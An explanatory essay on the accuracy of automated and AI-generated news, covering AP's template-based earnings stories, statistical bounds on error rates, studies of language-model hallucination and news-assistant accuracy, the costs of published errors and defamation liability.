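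AP logged the errors and sent them to Automated Insights, which adjusted the software. In October 2014, after about three months, AP began sending the stories straight to the wire. Philana Patterson, the editor in charge, described these steps to The Verge for its January 2015 article *AP's 'robot journalists' are writing their own stories now*. PollyVote's team had no proper system for tracking errors and later concluded that one would have helped.

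AP then left about ten companies, including Citigroup and Wells Fargo, out of the automation because their results needed more nuance. For another 120, such as Apple and Coca-Cola, a reporter updated the automated story or wrote a separate one. Staff watched 180 more in case they needed a follow-up. AP reviewed the lists every quarter.

Only the ten exclusions were certain to prevent errors, because updates and follow-ups come after the automated story is published. In 2017, AP's journalists were still watching for errors in published stories and correcting them, according to an AP report that Nieman Lab quotes.

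Kent's checklist recommends the same sequence to other newsrooms. They should test the software before publishing anything, then have an editor check every story, and move to automatic publication with spot checks "once the product proves itself". Kent does not say how many stories that should take.

### What a clean trial can prove

Statistics can supply the number. Suppose that a share p of the stories contain a material error and that each story is right or wrong independently of the others. The chance that n stories in a row are all free of material errors is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean run is very unlikely. To find the highest plausible error rate after such a run, look for the value of p that would produce it only 5% of the time:

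(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate, p, is about 3/n.

| Stories read, none with a material error | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong stories per quarter at that rate, if AP publishes 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90 |
| 300 | 1% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 |

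Reading 300 automated stories without finding an error would be just enough to support Ferrara's claim of a 1% error rate. To show that the rate was no higher than 0.1%, AP would have had to read a whole quarter's automated stories, again without finding an error. The true rate could be far below either figure, or even zero.

AP's trial, however, turned up a fair number of errors. A single material error in n stories raises the upper bound on the material error rate to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 stories. If AP then repairs the software, the count should, strictly speaking, start again, because the earlier stories came from a slightly different system.

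People also miss errors when they read. If they catch only a share d of the material errors, the trial limits p × d, and the upper bound on p becomes 3/(n × d). If they catch half, finding no errors in 300 stories shows only that the error rate is probably below 2%.

Reading more stories reduces these problems, but it may not help with rare events. Suppose one story in 5,000 is about a company whose stock has just split, and the software gets every such story wrong. A trial of 3,000 stories has a 55% chance of containing none of them. The bound of 0.1% still holds for the stories as a whole, because the overall error rate is 0.02%. But it gives no information about companies that have just split their stock, for which n is zero and the true error rate is 100%.

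When unusual events happen together, the bound can be wrong even for the average. For example, AP might read 3,000 stories in the autumn and find no errors, and then a new accounting rule might change how 5% of companies report their profits from January. If the template cannot handle the change, 150 of the next 3,000 stories will be wrong, 50 times as many as the bound allowed. Reading twice as many stories in the autumn would not help, because the calculation assumes that later stories resemble those in the trial.

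Testers can partly solve this by making up data for rare cases. Arria, a competitor of Wordsmith, lets template writers preview a story with different rows of test data. A writer could enter a company that split its stock yesterday, an earthquake from 2025 or a soccer team without a mascot. This is much faster than waiting for such cases to occur, but it covers only the ones somebody thinks of.

Spot checks after release can find some of the remaining errors. At RADAR, the British local news project, people check about one story in ten. If they read 25 of a template's 250 versions, they are very likely to notice a wrong sentence that appears in all of them, but a mistake in only one town's version has just a 10% chance of being in the sample.

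### Correcting the story or repairing the software

AP's rules require an editor's note with the word "correction" and forbid milder terms such as "recasts" or "fixes", according to Poynter (2018). *Correction*, for example, which corrects a story by Liedtke, states what AP got wrong, gives the right information and reprints the story. The original story had placed the same Netflix split in the previous week. So a story under a reporter's byline got the split wrong on the same day as the software did, though much less seriously.

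PollyVote, a research project, could fix its software and leave the faulty posts online, but a news agency also has to correct the stories. If it corrected only the stories, the next stock split would cause the same error. Doll describes how AP's developers change the code after editors catch an error so that it does not happen again.

Even a prompt correction may not reach the readers of the original story. Poynter counted 149 AP corrections to stories of all kinds between 20 January and 19 February 2018, and found uncorrected versions of more than half of them on other websites. One AP story said that a Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, had been beaten to death, when in fact he had survived. AP corrected the story six days later, but the original remained on newspaper and broadcaster websites across the United States.

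This happens because AP's customers copy its stories into their own systems, where AP cannot change them. Poynter suggests adding code to each story that would automatically check for corrections and display a notice. Splinter reported that most sites replaced the Netflix story, but journalists had noticed that error within hours. A mistake about a company that few people follow is less likely to get the same attention.

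AP was publishing about 2,000 stories a day, so 149 corrections in a month is a correction rate of roughly 0.24%. That is well below the 1% error rate Ferrara gave for the automated earnings stories. The automated stories may have been less accurate than the rest of AP's work, but it is at least as likely that AP never corrected many of its errors.

A template system makes the other bad stories easier to find. If the newsroom has kept the data behind each story, it can run the repaired software on that data and see which stories change. PollyVote's software would make this harder because, as Graefe explains in the Columbia Journalism Review, it chose among wordings at random. A second run would change nearly every text, including the correct ones. The newsroom would have to save those random choices as well, or compare only the figures and the claims, such as whether a company beat its forecast.

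## How generative models go wrong, and how often

PollyVote's software chose at random among sentences that people had written. A generative model also chooses at random, but one word at a time, using probabilities it learned in training. It can therefore produce a claim that nobody wrote and that isn't in any data feed.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. A template with no date to insert would have left a gap or printed the name of the missing variable, as happened at the *Columbus Dispatch*, but the model gave plausible, wrong dates.

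### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such answers to the two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns from a huge collection of text which sentences are probable. This works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from anything else about them. A model that has not learned the date can still write an ordinary sentence with the wrong one.

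This would happen even if every sentence in the training text were true. Imagine testing the model on a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half false, to see how many it misjudges. The paper proves that the share of false statements in what the model writes has a lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers to a question, and E is the number of wrong ones. For a question about someone's birthday, the right date and "I don't know" are both valid and the other 364 dates are wrong, so V/E is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore write a wrong birthday at least about 19% of the time.

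The factor of two comes from using the model's own probabilities as the judge. The judge accepts a date if the model would write it with a probability above 1/364. Wrong answers make up half the test, so each wrong date has a weight of only 1/728. Every wrong date the judge accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the share misjudged. If the judge rejects the right date, the model gives that date a probability of 1/364 or less, and most of the remaining probability goes to wrong dates.

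Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many texts. A date that appears only once, perhaps in an obituary, is much harder to get right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Local news often covers people whom few other texts mention, so a model writing it from memory would probably do worse than one writing about presidents.

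Hallucination is not inevitable, though. A program could answer questions using a database of answers and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. A template system with good data works in much the same way, so it covers few subjects.

In the second stage, developers train the model further, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues blame the hallucinations that remain on the tests developers use to measure progress. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, a guess earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

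The paper's remedy is to announce a confidence level t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 90%, an error loses nine points. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the model should decline, while at 95% confidence it is half a point. A newspaper would prefer this scoring because leaving out a detail usually does it less harm than getting the detail wrong.

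Assistants seem to decline questions less often than they used to. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a large test of how assistants answer questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that the assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. This fits the argument about grading but does not prove it, because assistants had also started searching the web, which gave them more information to answer with.

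The argument is strongest for facts that a model has to recall. Newsrooms often supply the facts instead, as Bergens Tidende does when its program shortens a finished article. This removes much of the need to guess, but some errors remain. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the question. A related model that reasons step by step before answering answered correctly, so better models can remove some of these errors.

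A model may also rely on what it learned in training even when that conflicts with the document it was given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes this to alignment training, in which developers shape how a model behaves. This error would be a particular problem for news, which often reports that something has changed. In May 2025, Microsoft's Copilot gave the Dutch broadcaster NOS an answer that named Francis as the current pope and also included the date of his death.

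### How these errors differ from template errors

Generative models can make a much wider range of errors than template systems. A template system can insert a wrong value, choose the wrong sentence or leave something out, but a person has written every sentence it can choose. PollyVote's team could have read all of its roughly 1,000 sentences, but nobody could list every sentence a generative model might produce. In the EBU test, Perplexity generated a claim that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, which the law does not regulate. Gemini generated a claim that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", when the tariffs were a punishment for not stopping fentanyl trafficking. An editor is unlikely to have written a rule in advance against either mistake.

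Template errors recur whenever the data meet the same conditions. A generative model can get the same question wrong in three different ways, as it did with Kalai's birthday, and might get it right the fourth time. But its errors are less independent than a reporter's typos, because a tendency such as using old information over new can cause errors in different words and on different subjects. ChatGPT and Gemini, for example, also named Francis as pope after his death. An editor who finds one bad text therefore learns something about the model but cannot look up the other bad texts the way AP could, by listing every company with a recent stock split.

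A generative model also has no single rule to repair. A newsroom can rewrite its instructions to the model, or train it further, and then measure whether errors have become rarer, but they may become rarer in one kind of text and more common in another. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, trained a mid-sized version of the open model Qwen3 on about 40,000 examples of data paired with human-written text. Its errors per text fell from 0.59 to 0.16 in ice hockey reports but rose from 3.37 to 5.21 in weather forecasts.

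Finally, errors in generated text are harder to see than errors from templates. Leftover brackets look wrong to anyone, and a reported 71% fall in Netflix's share price looked wrong to journalists within hours. Some template errors are invisible to readers, such as a profit forecast that is off by two cents. Errors in generated text are usually invisible, because the model is good at producing text that sounds right. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members could not "withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, the leader's words were "savage pay cuts". Someone who read only the answer would have no reason to doubt the quotation.

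### A summary printed as a quotation

The *New York Times* made a similar mistake in 2026. On 14 April its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" in a speech in March. The article appeared on page A7 of the printed newspaper, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The newspaper corrected it on 1 May.

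Poilievre had not said it. According to the editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The editors added that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. The corrected article quotes a speech from April in which Poilievre did not call the politicians turncoats.

This is an error of attribution. The sentence might have been a fair summary, and a reader who knew Poilievre's politics would have found it believable, but as a quotation it was false, whatever Poilievre thinks of people who change parties. Checking whether the claim was plausible would not have caught the error. Someone had to look for the words in the speech, as one reader did before asking about the quotation online the next day.

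A reporter put the words into the article, so this was not a case of unchecked publication. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists it among many cases in which people at news organisations missed errors in generated text. Such a list cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many generated texts contained no errors.

In the EBU test, 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation had a significant problem with its accuracy. The figure was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. Some quotations were invented, some were altered, and some were accurate but attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT, for instance, credited President Zelensky with a remark by the Ukrainian economy minister, although the source it cited identified the speaker correctly.

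### Questions about a set of documents

Reporters on a long investigation may want to question hundreds of documents at once. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three tools for this on 300 documents about American attempts to ban TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. In July and August 2025, they asked each tool five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific, and varied how many of the documents it had. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave only ten answers because it could not take all 300 documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's own documents, gave 15 each.

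One of the researchers then went through the answers sentence by sentence. Twelve of the 40 contained at least one hallucination: four from ChatGPT (40% of its answers), six from Gemini (40%) and two from NotebookLM (13%). With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 40% for NotebookLM and from 16% to 68% for Gemini. NotebookLM may well be better, perhaps because it has to cite its sources, but the test is too small to establish by how much.

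The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. A few answers contained invented quotations, but the names and numbers were mostly right. The tools went wrong when they interpreted their sources. They described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated that, and they presented a senator's opinion about TikTok, given at a hearing, as fact. Hagar and colleagues call this second error attribution drift. The *Times* error was the reverse, since a summary was wrongly attributed to a speaker, but both errors misstate who said what.

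Some of these errors are immaterial. A newspaper would be unlikely to print a correction about an article's intended audience, but it would probably have to correct ChatGPT's claim that American lawmakers meant the ban as a response to Chinese policy, which appeared nowhere in the document ChatGPT cited. The researchers rated about half the hallucinations as moderate, meaning false but plausible, and another 14% as alarming. Faulty answers also tended to contain several hallucinations, four on average for Gemini, so a person who finds one has good reason to read the rest closely.

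For *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of generated summaries of clinical trials from 1 (clearly unfaithful) to 3 (fully faithful). The three models averaged 2.73 for their handling of statistics but only 1.55 for avoiding claims that were not in the trial record. They also tended to make the results sound a little better than they were. An editor who checks only the figures in a generated text would miss many of these problems.

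### Writing from data

The fairest way to compare a generative model with a template system is to give the model the same kind of input. Song and colleagues did this with 100 test inputs in each of five areas: ice hockey reports, weather forecasts, phone descriptions, chart captions, and descriptions of things listed in Wikidata, a public database. GPT-5.1 compared every text with its data and marked the errors. People checked a sample, and their ranking of the systems was close to GPT-5.1's, though they often disagreed with one another about which claims were misleading.

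GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 0.12 errors per Wikidata description, 0.37 per hockey report, 0.53 per chart caption, 0.76 per weather forecast and 1.05 per phone description. One text can contain several errors, so these averages are not error rates in the sense of p. At most 37% of the hockey reports contained an error, and fewer did if the errors clustered as they did in the TikTok answers. The average for phone descriptions sets no useful limit because it is above 1.

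Weather was the hardest area for most of the models, although automated journalism began there. The early software used fixed rules to pick out the important values. A generative model has to select which values to mention from a long series without such rules, and each choice can be wrong.

A large version of Qwen3 with extra training did best, averaging 0.02 errors per hockey report, or two errors in 100 texts. That is not far from the 1% error rate that Lou Ferrara gave for AP's automated earnings stories. By the same reasoning as for a clean trial, the true rate could still be about 6%. The same model averaged 1.86 errors per weather forecast. A generative model may therefore match a template system on a narrow and regular task, but a newsroom could usually use a template for such a task.

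Smaller and older models do much worse. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Zdeněk Kasner and Ondřej Dušek in which several small open models wrote generally fluent texts, but 76% to 86% of them contained at least one error.

### Questions about the news

The EBU test is the largest in which journalists judged the answers. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions that came from real audiences. Journalists evaluated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of them.

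A decision about publishing should use the 20% of answers that had a significant accuracy problem rather than the overall figure of 45%, because an accuracy problem is closer to a material error. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing or irrelevant link, which affected 31% of answers. The difference matters most for Gemini, which had significant problems in 76% of its answers. That was about twice the rate of any other assistant, but nearly all of the gap came from sourcing. Significant accuracy problems affected between 18% and 22% of answers for each of the four assistants.

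How often answers had problems depended more on the question than on the assistant. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of those about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did best on settled facts and worst when the facts were changing or the answer depended on interpretation, as is the case with much of the news.

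The assistants had improved since the BBC's first test in December 2024. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with an accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from Gemini, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not become more accurate. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the first test used paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones.

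The EBU and its members wanted to repeat the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the 2025 results. The closest thing to a follow-up is a separate team's study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories, in six languages.

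Four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash was the best at 95.6%, while GPT-5 reached 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. Some of the apparent huge improvement on the year before is surely real, but each question asked for only one detail, such as a place or a number, and offered five possible answers. When the researchers removed the options in a smaller test, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points for the best systems and by 16 to 17 on average. The questions also didn't test whether the chatbots could write several accurate paragraphs about an event.

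More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbots found the wrong source or none at all. When they had the right source, they almost always answered correctly, which is encouraging for newsrooms that supply the source themselves. Sourcing problems also help explain why accuracy was 79% in Hindi, against 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, so they often missed details in the local story.

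The chatbots were much easier to mislead than these scores suggest. Suzgun and colleagues altered some questions to include a subtle false assumption, the kind someone might make when they half remember a story. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions then scored between 19% and 70%. The most easily misled model accepted the false assumption 64% of the time. A reporter who gives a model a mistaken brief could get back a paragraph that states the mistake as fact.

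Chatbots seem to resist well-known falsehoods better than small mistakes in a reporter's question. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They built questions around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A chatbot can find published corrections of a famous falsehood, but nobody has yet corrected a small mistake in a question it has just been asked.

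### Summaries of a supplied text

Summarising a supplied text should be much safer, because the model doesn't have to find information and has little to recall. Results from Vectara, an AI company that publishes a ranking of models, seemed to confirm this. In its test, a model summarises short articles and another program checks the summaries for information that was not in the originals. In August 2025, the best model on Vectara's list had added such information to 0.6% of its summaries, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.7%.

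Vectara then introduced a harder set of documents, which it keeps private. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10.4% on this set and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 10.6%. Models released since then may do better. The Gemini and Claude models are newer than the ones that had scored below 1%, and a year of development is unlikely to have made summaries 15 times worse, so the change of documents probably explains most of the difference.

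Measured hallucination rates also depend on the program that judges the summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, which judges text using examples of hallucinations marked by people. It covers summaries, answers to questions and texts written from data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for an open Qwen model, with GPT-4.1 at 11.9%.

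These percentages only approximate the error rate a newsroom needs. They include any unsupported information, even true and harmless details that the model added from memory, which a newspaper would not correct. But they do not include summaries that omit a sentence that changes the meaning of the story, or mistakes in the original article that a faithful summary repeats.

### Why a rate for one task does not apply to another

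| Task | What the test counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about up to 300 documents (Hagar and colleagues, 2025) | Answers with any hallucination | 13% to 40%, depending on the tool |
| Hockey reports from data, GPT-4.1 (Song and colleagues, 2026) | Errors per text | 0.37 |
| Audience questions about the news (EBU, 2025) | Answers with a significant accuracy problem | 18% to 22% |
| Multiple-choice questions about the news (Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) | Wrong answers | 4% to 31% |
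| Summaries of the older, easier documents (Vectara, 2025) | Summaries with unsupported information | From 0.6% |
| Summaries of the newer, harder documents (Intelligibberish, 2026) | Summaries with unsupported information | About 10% for two leading models |

Someone could pick a number from this table to support almost any policy. An editor could cite 0.6% to argue for publishing summaries unchecked, and a colleague could cite 40% to argue against it. Both numbers are accurate, but neither was measured on that newsroom's summaries.

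Length alone can make a large difference to how often a text contains an error. Suppose that each claim a model writes has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A summary with five claims then has a 5% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049), and an article with 40 claims has a 33% chance. If errors cluster, the figure for the article will be lower, but a newsroom that tested only summaries before publishing articles would still underestimate how many of the articles contain errors.

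A model's error rate depends on the subject, even when the type of input stays the same. GPT-4.1 made nearly nine times as many errors per phone description as per Wikidata description, so a single average would have understated the errors for phones and overstated them for Wikidata. Similarly, an error rate that a newsroom measures on its summaries in a quiet month may not hold when it uses the model to summarize news of an earthquake, when the number of deaths changes by the hour.

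An error rate also describes only the version of the model that was tested. A newsroom decides when to change the rules of a template system, but the supplier of a commercial model may replace the version behind the same product name, as happened between the two BBC tests. Some of the change may be an improvement, as it was for Gemini, but the newsroom cannot know that from the earlier count.

So the newsroom has to estimate p from its own texts, produced with the model, sources and instructions it will use. Someone has to compare each text in the sample with its source, as AP's journalists did with the press releases. About 300 summaries without a material error would support a limit of 1%. If the true rate were 10%, the first error would probably turn up within the first seven summaries.

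## What a published error costs

To decide whether it can publish texts without a human check, a newsroom needs to know how much harm an error does as well as how often errors occur. One wrong score in a hundred soccer reports is a nuisance, but one wrong name in a hundred arrest reports could get somebody fired. The error rate, p, is 1% in both cases, but the loss, L, is far higher for the arrest reports.

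Readers bear part of this loss when they act on a false statement. The people and companies in the story bear another part, and the publisher bears the rest:

L = (readers who act on the error × cost to each) + harm to those in the story + cost to the publisher

The number of readers who act on a published error depends on how many see it, how quickly they act and how soon a correction reaches them.

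Suppose a local news site wrongly reports that a restaurant has closed. Of the 5,000 people who read the story, 100 who had planned to eat there that week go somewhere else. If the evening is worth $5 less to each of them, readers lose $500. The restaurant loses $20 of profit on each of them, or $2,000. The site spends $10 worth of an editor's time on a correction, for a total of $2,510. If the correction reached half of the 100 before they went out, readers would lose $250 and the restaurant $1,000. The site would still spend $10, so the total would fall to $1,260.

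### Readers who trade on the news

Even dull text can lead people to trade shares. Blankespoor, deHaan and Zhu's study of AP's automated earnings stories covered 2,433 companies, according to *Automated Content Production*. About two-thirds of them received some automated coverage within a year, and trading in their shares rose by about 11% compared with the rest. Nieman Lab reported that an early version of the study put the increase at 38%, so the estimate seems to depend a good deal on how the researchers made the comparison.

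The extra trades probably came from ordinary investors rather than professionals. *I, Robot Journalist*, an account from the Foster School of Business, at the university where two of the researchers worked, says the stories did not affect how quickly share prices reached their proper level. Professional investors get the figures within seconds of a company's announcement, so the large price movements are over by the time AP's story appears.

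Trading by professional investors limits the harm an error in an earnings story can do. If AP wrongly reports that a company missed its forecasts, a reader might sell $2,000 worth of shares. But professionals have already read the real figures and set the price accordingly, so the reader gets about what the shares are worth and loses little more than the cost of the trade. Readers are less protected when the company is very small, because a few dozen misled sellers could push the price down by themselves.

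Automated publishing failed shareholders in United Airlines in September 2008. An undated article about the airline's 2002 bankruptcy appeared among the most viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. Google's news software found it and, according to PBS's *United Airlines Tallies Damage From False Stock Report*, gave it the date of the search. The next morning, an employee of a financial information company mistook it for news of a new bankruptcy and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for traders. The timeline below comes from *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009).

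| Time on 8 September | What happened | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The summary goes to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:07 | The NASDAQ exchange halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Trading halted |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg posts a correction | Trading halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
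| Close | | $10.92 |

At the lowest point, United had lost about $1.2 billion of its market value, and United and four other big American airlines had together lost about $3.5 billion. The losses fell mainly on shareholders who sold, because most held their shares and the price recovered. Someone who sold 100 shares at $3.00 got $792 less than they would have at the close.

L should include the seller's full loss, even though whoever bought those shares gained the $792. An economist might say that the error mostly moved money from one person to another, but a publisher can hardly claim credit for a stranger's gain.

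No machine wrote the United article, and a person looked at it before it reached traders, although it gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12. The case still shows how fast a loss can build up. The price began falling steeply at about 10:57 and reached its low three minutes later, so even a correction within five minutes would have come too late for the people who sold at the worst price.

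### What a correction can repair

The United correction was about as good as a correction can be. Bloomberg reported the denial 23 minutes after the first summary, on the same screens, to people with strong reason to pay attention. The shares still ended the day 11.2% below the previous close.

Other things may have pushed the price down that day, so Carvalho and colleagues estimated what it would have been without the false story, using a model based on the general stock market, an index of airline shares and the price of oil. After three trading sessions United's shares were still lower than the model could plausibly explain, and they reached the predicted level only on the seventh day after the episode. The researchers tested possible reasons for the slow recovery, such as the shares becoming harder to trade or investors doubting the quality of information about United, and found no evidence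 for any of them. Their model explains only about 40% of the movements in United's price, and this was the week before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, so I would not put much weight on the exact number of days.

Most errors are never corrected. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, has asked newspapers' sources whether the stories were accurate. In the largest survey, of 22 American newspapers, sources found at least one error in more than 59% of local news and feature stories, as Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. That figure includes matters of judgement, such as overemphasis. Jonathan Stray, who has proposed that newsrooms sample their own stories for accuracy, puts the share with a plain factual error at 48%. Surveys going back to 1936 found errors of either type in 41% to 61% of stories. Swiss newspapers do about as badly, according to Poynter (2012).

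Maier then examined whether newspapers corrected their faulty stories. According to Slate, researchers clipped 3,600 stories from ten newspapers and contacted a main source for each. About 69% of the sources replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, or just under 2%. Of the sources, 130 said they had told the newspaper about a mistake, but only four corrections followed.

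Sources can be wrong too, and some have reasons to dislike a story. Most of the errors were also small, such as a wrong age or job title, and many sources thought the errors they found were too trivial to correct. So the share of stories with a material error was probably well below half. But some sources did not report errors because they thought a correction would do little good or feared the newspaper would retaliate.

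Counting corrections is a misleading way to measure accuracy. The sources found factual errors in 49% of the roughly 2,480 stories they assessed, but there were only 23 corrections, equal to 0.9% of the stories. An editor who counted only corrections would have concluded that about 1% of the stories were wrong. Lou Ferrara of AP gave the same 1% figure for automated earnings stories, so it matters whether AP counted errors or corrections. The number of corrections also depends on how hard a newsroom looks for mistakes. When National Public Radio began looking in earnest, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years.

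A generative model with an error in 20% of its texts is not necessarily better than a newspaper, because the two error rates count different things. Maier's sources had first-hand knowledge of the events and would have noticed a wrong middle initial, while the journalists in the EBU's test counted only significant problems. Still, newspapers were worth publishing despite the errors the surveys found, so the average error in a local story must do fairly little harm. Requiring machine-written text to be free of errors would hold it to a stricter standard than newspapers have ever met.

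### When the error is about someone

A few errors do far more damage than the average one, and many of these are false accusations. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, lost customers after Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Its executives tried to correct the statement with Google's own tools but failed, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). Its founder, Justin Nielsen, said that once customers see such a warning, "it's damn near impossible to win them back". The company claims losses of $110 million to $210 million, according to Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*. A company suing for damages has a strong incentive to claim a high figure, but even 1% of the lower one is more than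 a million dollars for one false statement.

One such case can greatly raise the average cost of an error. If 999 errors cost $10 each and one costs $1 million, the average is about $1,010, but a newsroom that studied a hundred ordinary errors would probably estimate it at $10. It is better to estimate L separately for texts that could accuse someone of wrongdoing, which is presumably one reason Redazione Zero's charter excludes crime and court reporting.

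An accusation can also implicate someone the writer has never heard of. In August 2025 the *Daily Mail* published a mother's confession, under the name Anna Melton, that she had taken cocaine at a child's birthday party. The newspaper had made up the name and the story. But a real Anna Melton worked in public relations and, like the woman in the article, had young sons and a husband in IT. Her mother read the article and believed it.

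Melton suspected that AI had written the piece, which the publisher denied. *Artemus Jones in the 21st Century* (Cochrane, 2026) is her solicitor's account, so it gives one side, but the outcome is public. The publisher removed the article, apologised online and in print, and paid substantial damages and costs. A generative model that invents a person for an anecdote could easily name a real one in the same way, because plausible names tend to belong to somebody.

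### Who is liable for automated text

Defamation law makes publishers pay for some of this damage. How careless a publisher must have been to be liable varies by country. In England, the publisher's intention does not matter. In 1910 the House of Lords held a newspaper liable to a barrister called Artemus Jones, although the newspaper believed it had invented him. A claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, but a publisher cannot escape liability by saying that nobody read the text before it was published.

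In the United States the claimant must also prove fault. The test depends on who the claimant is:

- A private person generally has to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Tennessee's version, for example, includes negligence in failing to find out whether the statement was true.
- A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

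Both rules appear in Adams (2026), a Delaware court's decision in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Actual malice has to exist in the mind of a person responsible for the publication, so a senator could struggle to prove it if nobody at the newsroom had read the text. A shopkeeper would only need to show carelessness, and the newsroom could expect to be asked why nobody had read it. AP could point to a year of testing and a vetted data supplier, but a newsroom that had connected a generative model to its website the week before would have a weaker answer. In Reynolds Journalism Institute's *A robot commits libel. Who is responsible?*, media law researcher Amy Kristin Sanders says that not understanding the technology is "not a defense".

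In the best-known American case so far, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it generated a false claim that Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, gives the court's three reasons: a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and there were no damages to recover. Riehl had seen several warnings about inaccuracy and worked out that the claim was false.

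A news organisation should take little comfort from this. Walters lost largely because the error had one reader, who did not believe it. A published article may have thousands of readers, who read it because they expect it to be true. A publisher could warn readers above every story that it may be false, but that would remove much of their reason for reading it.

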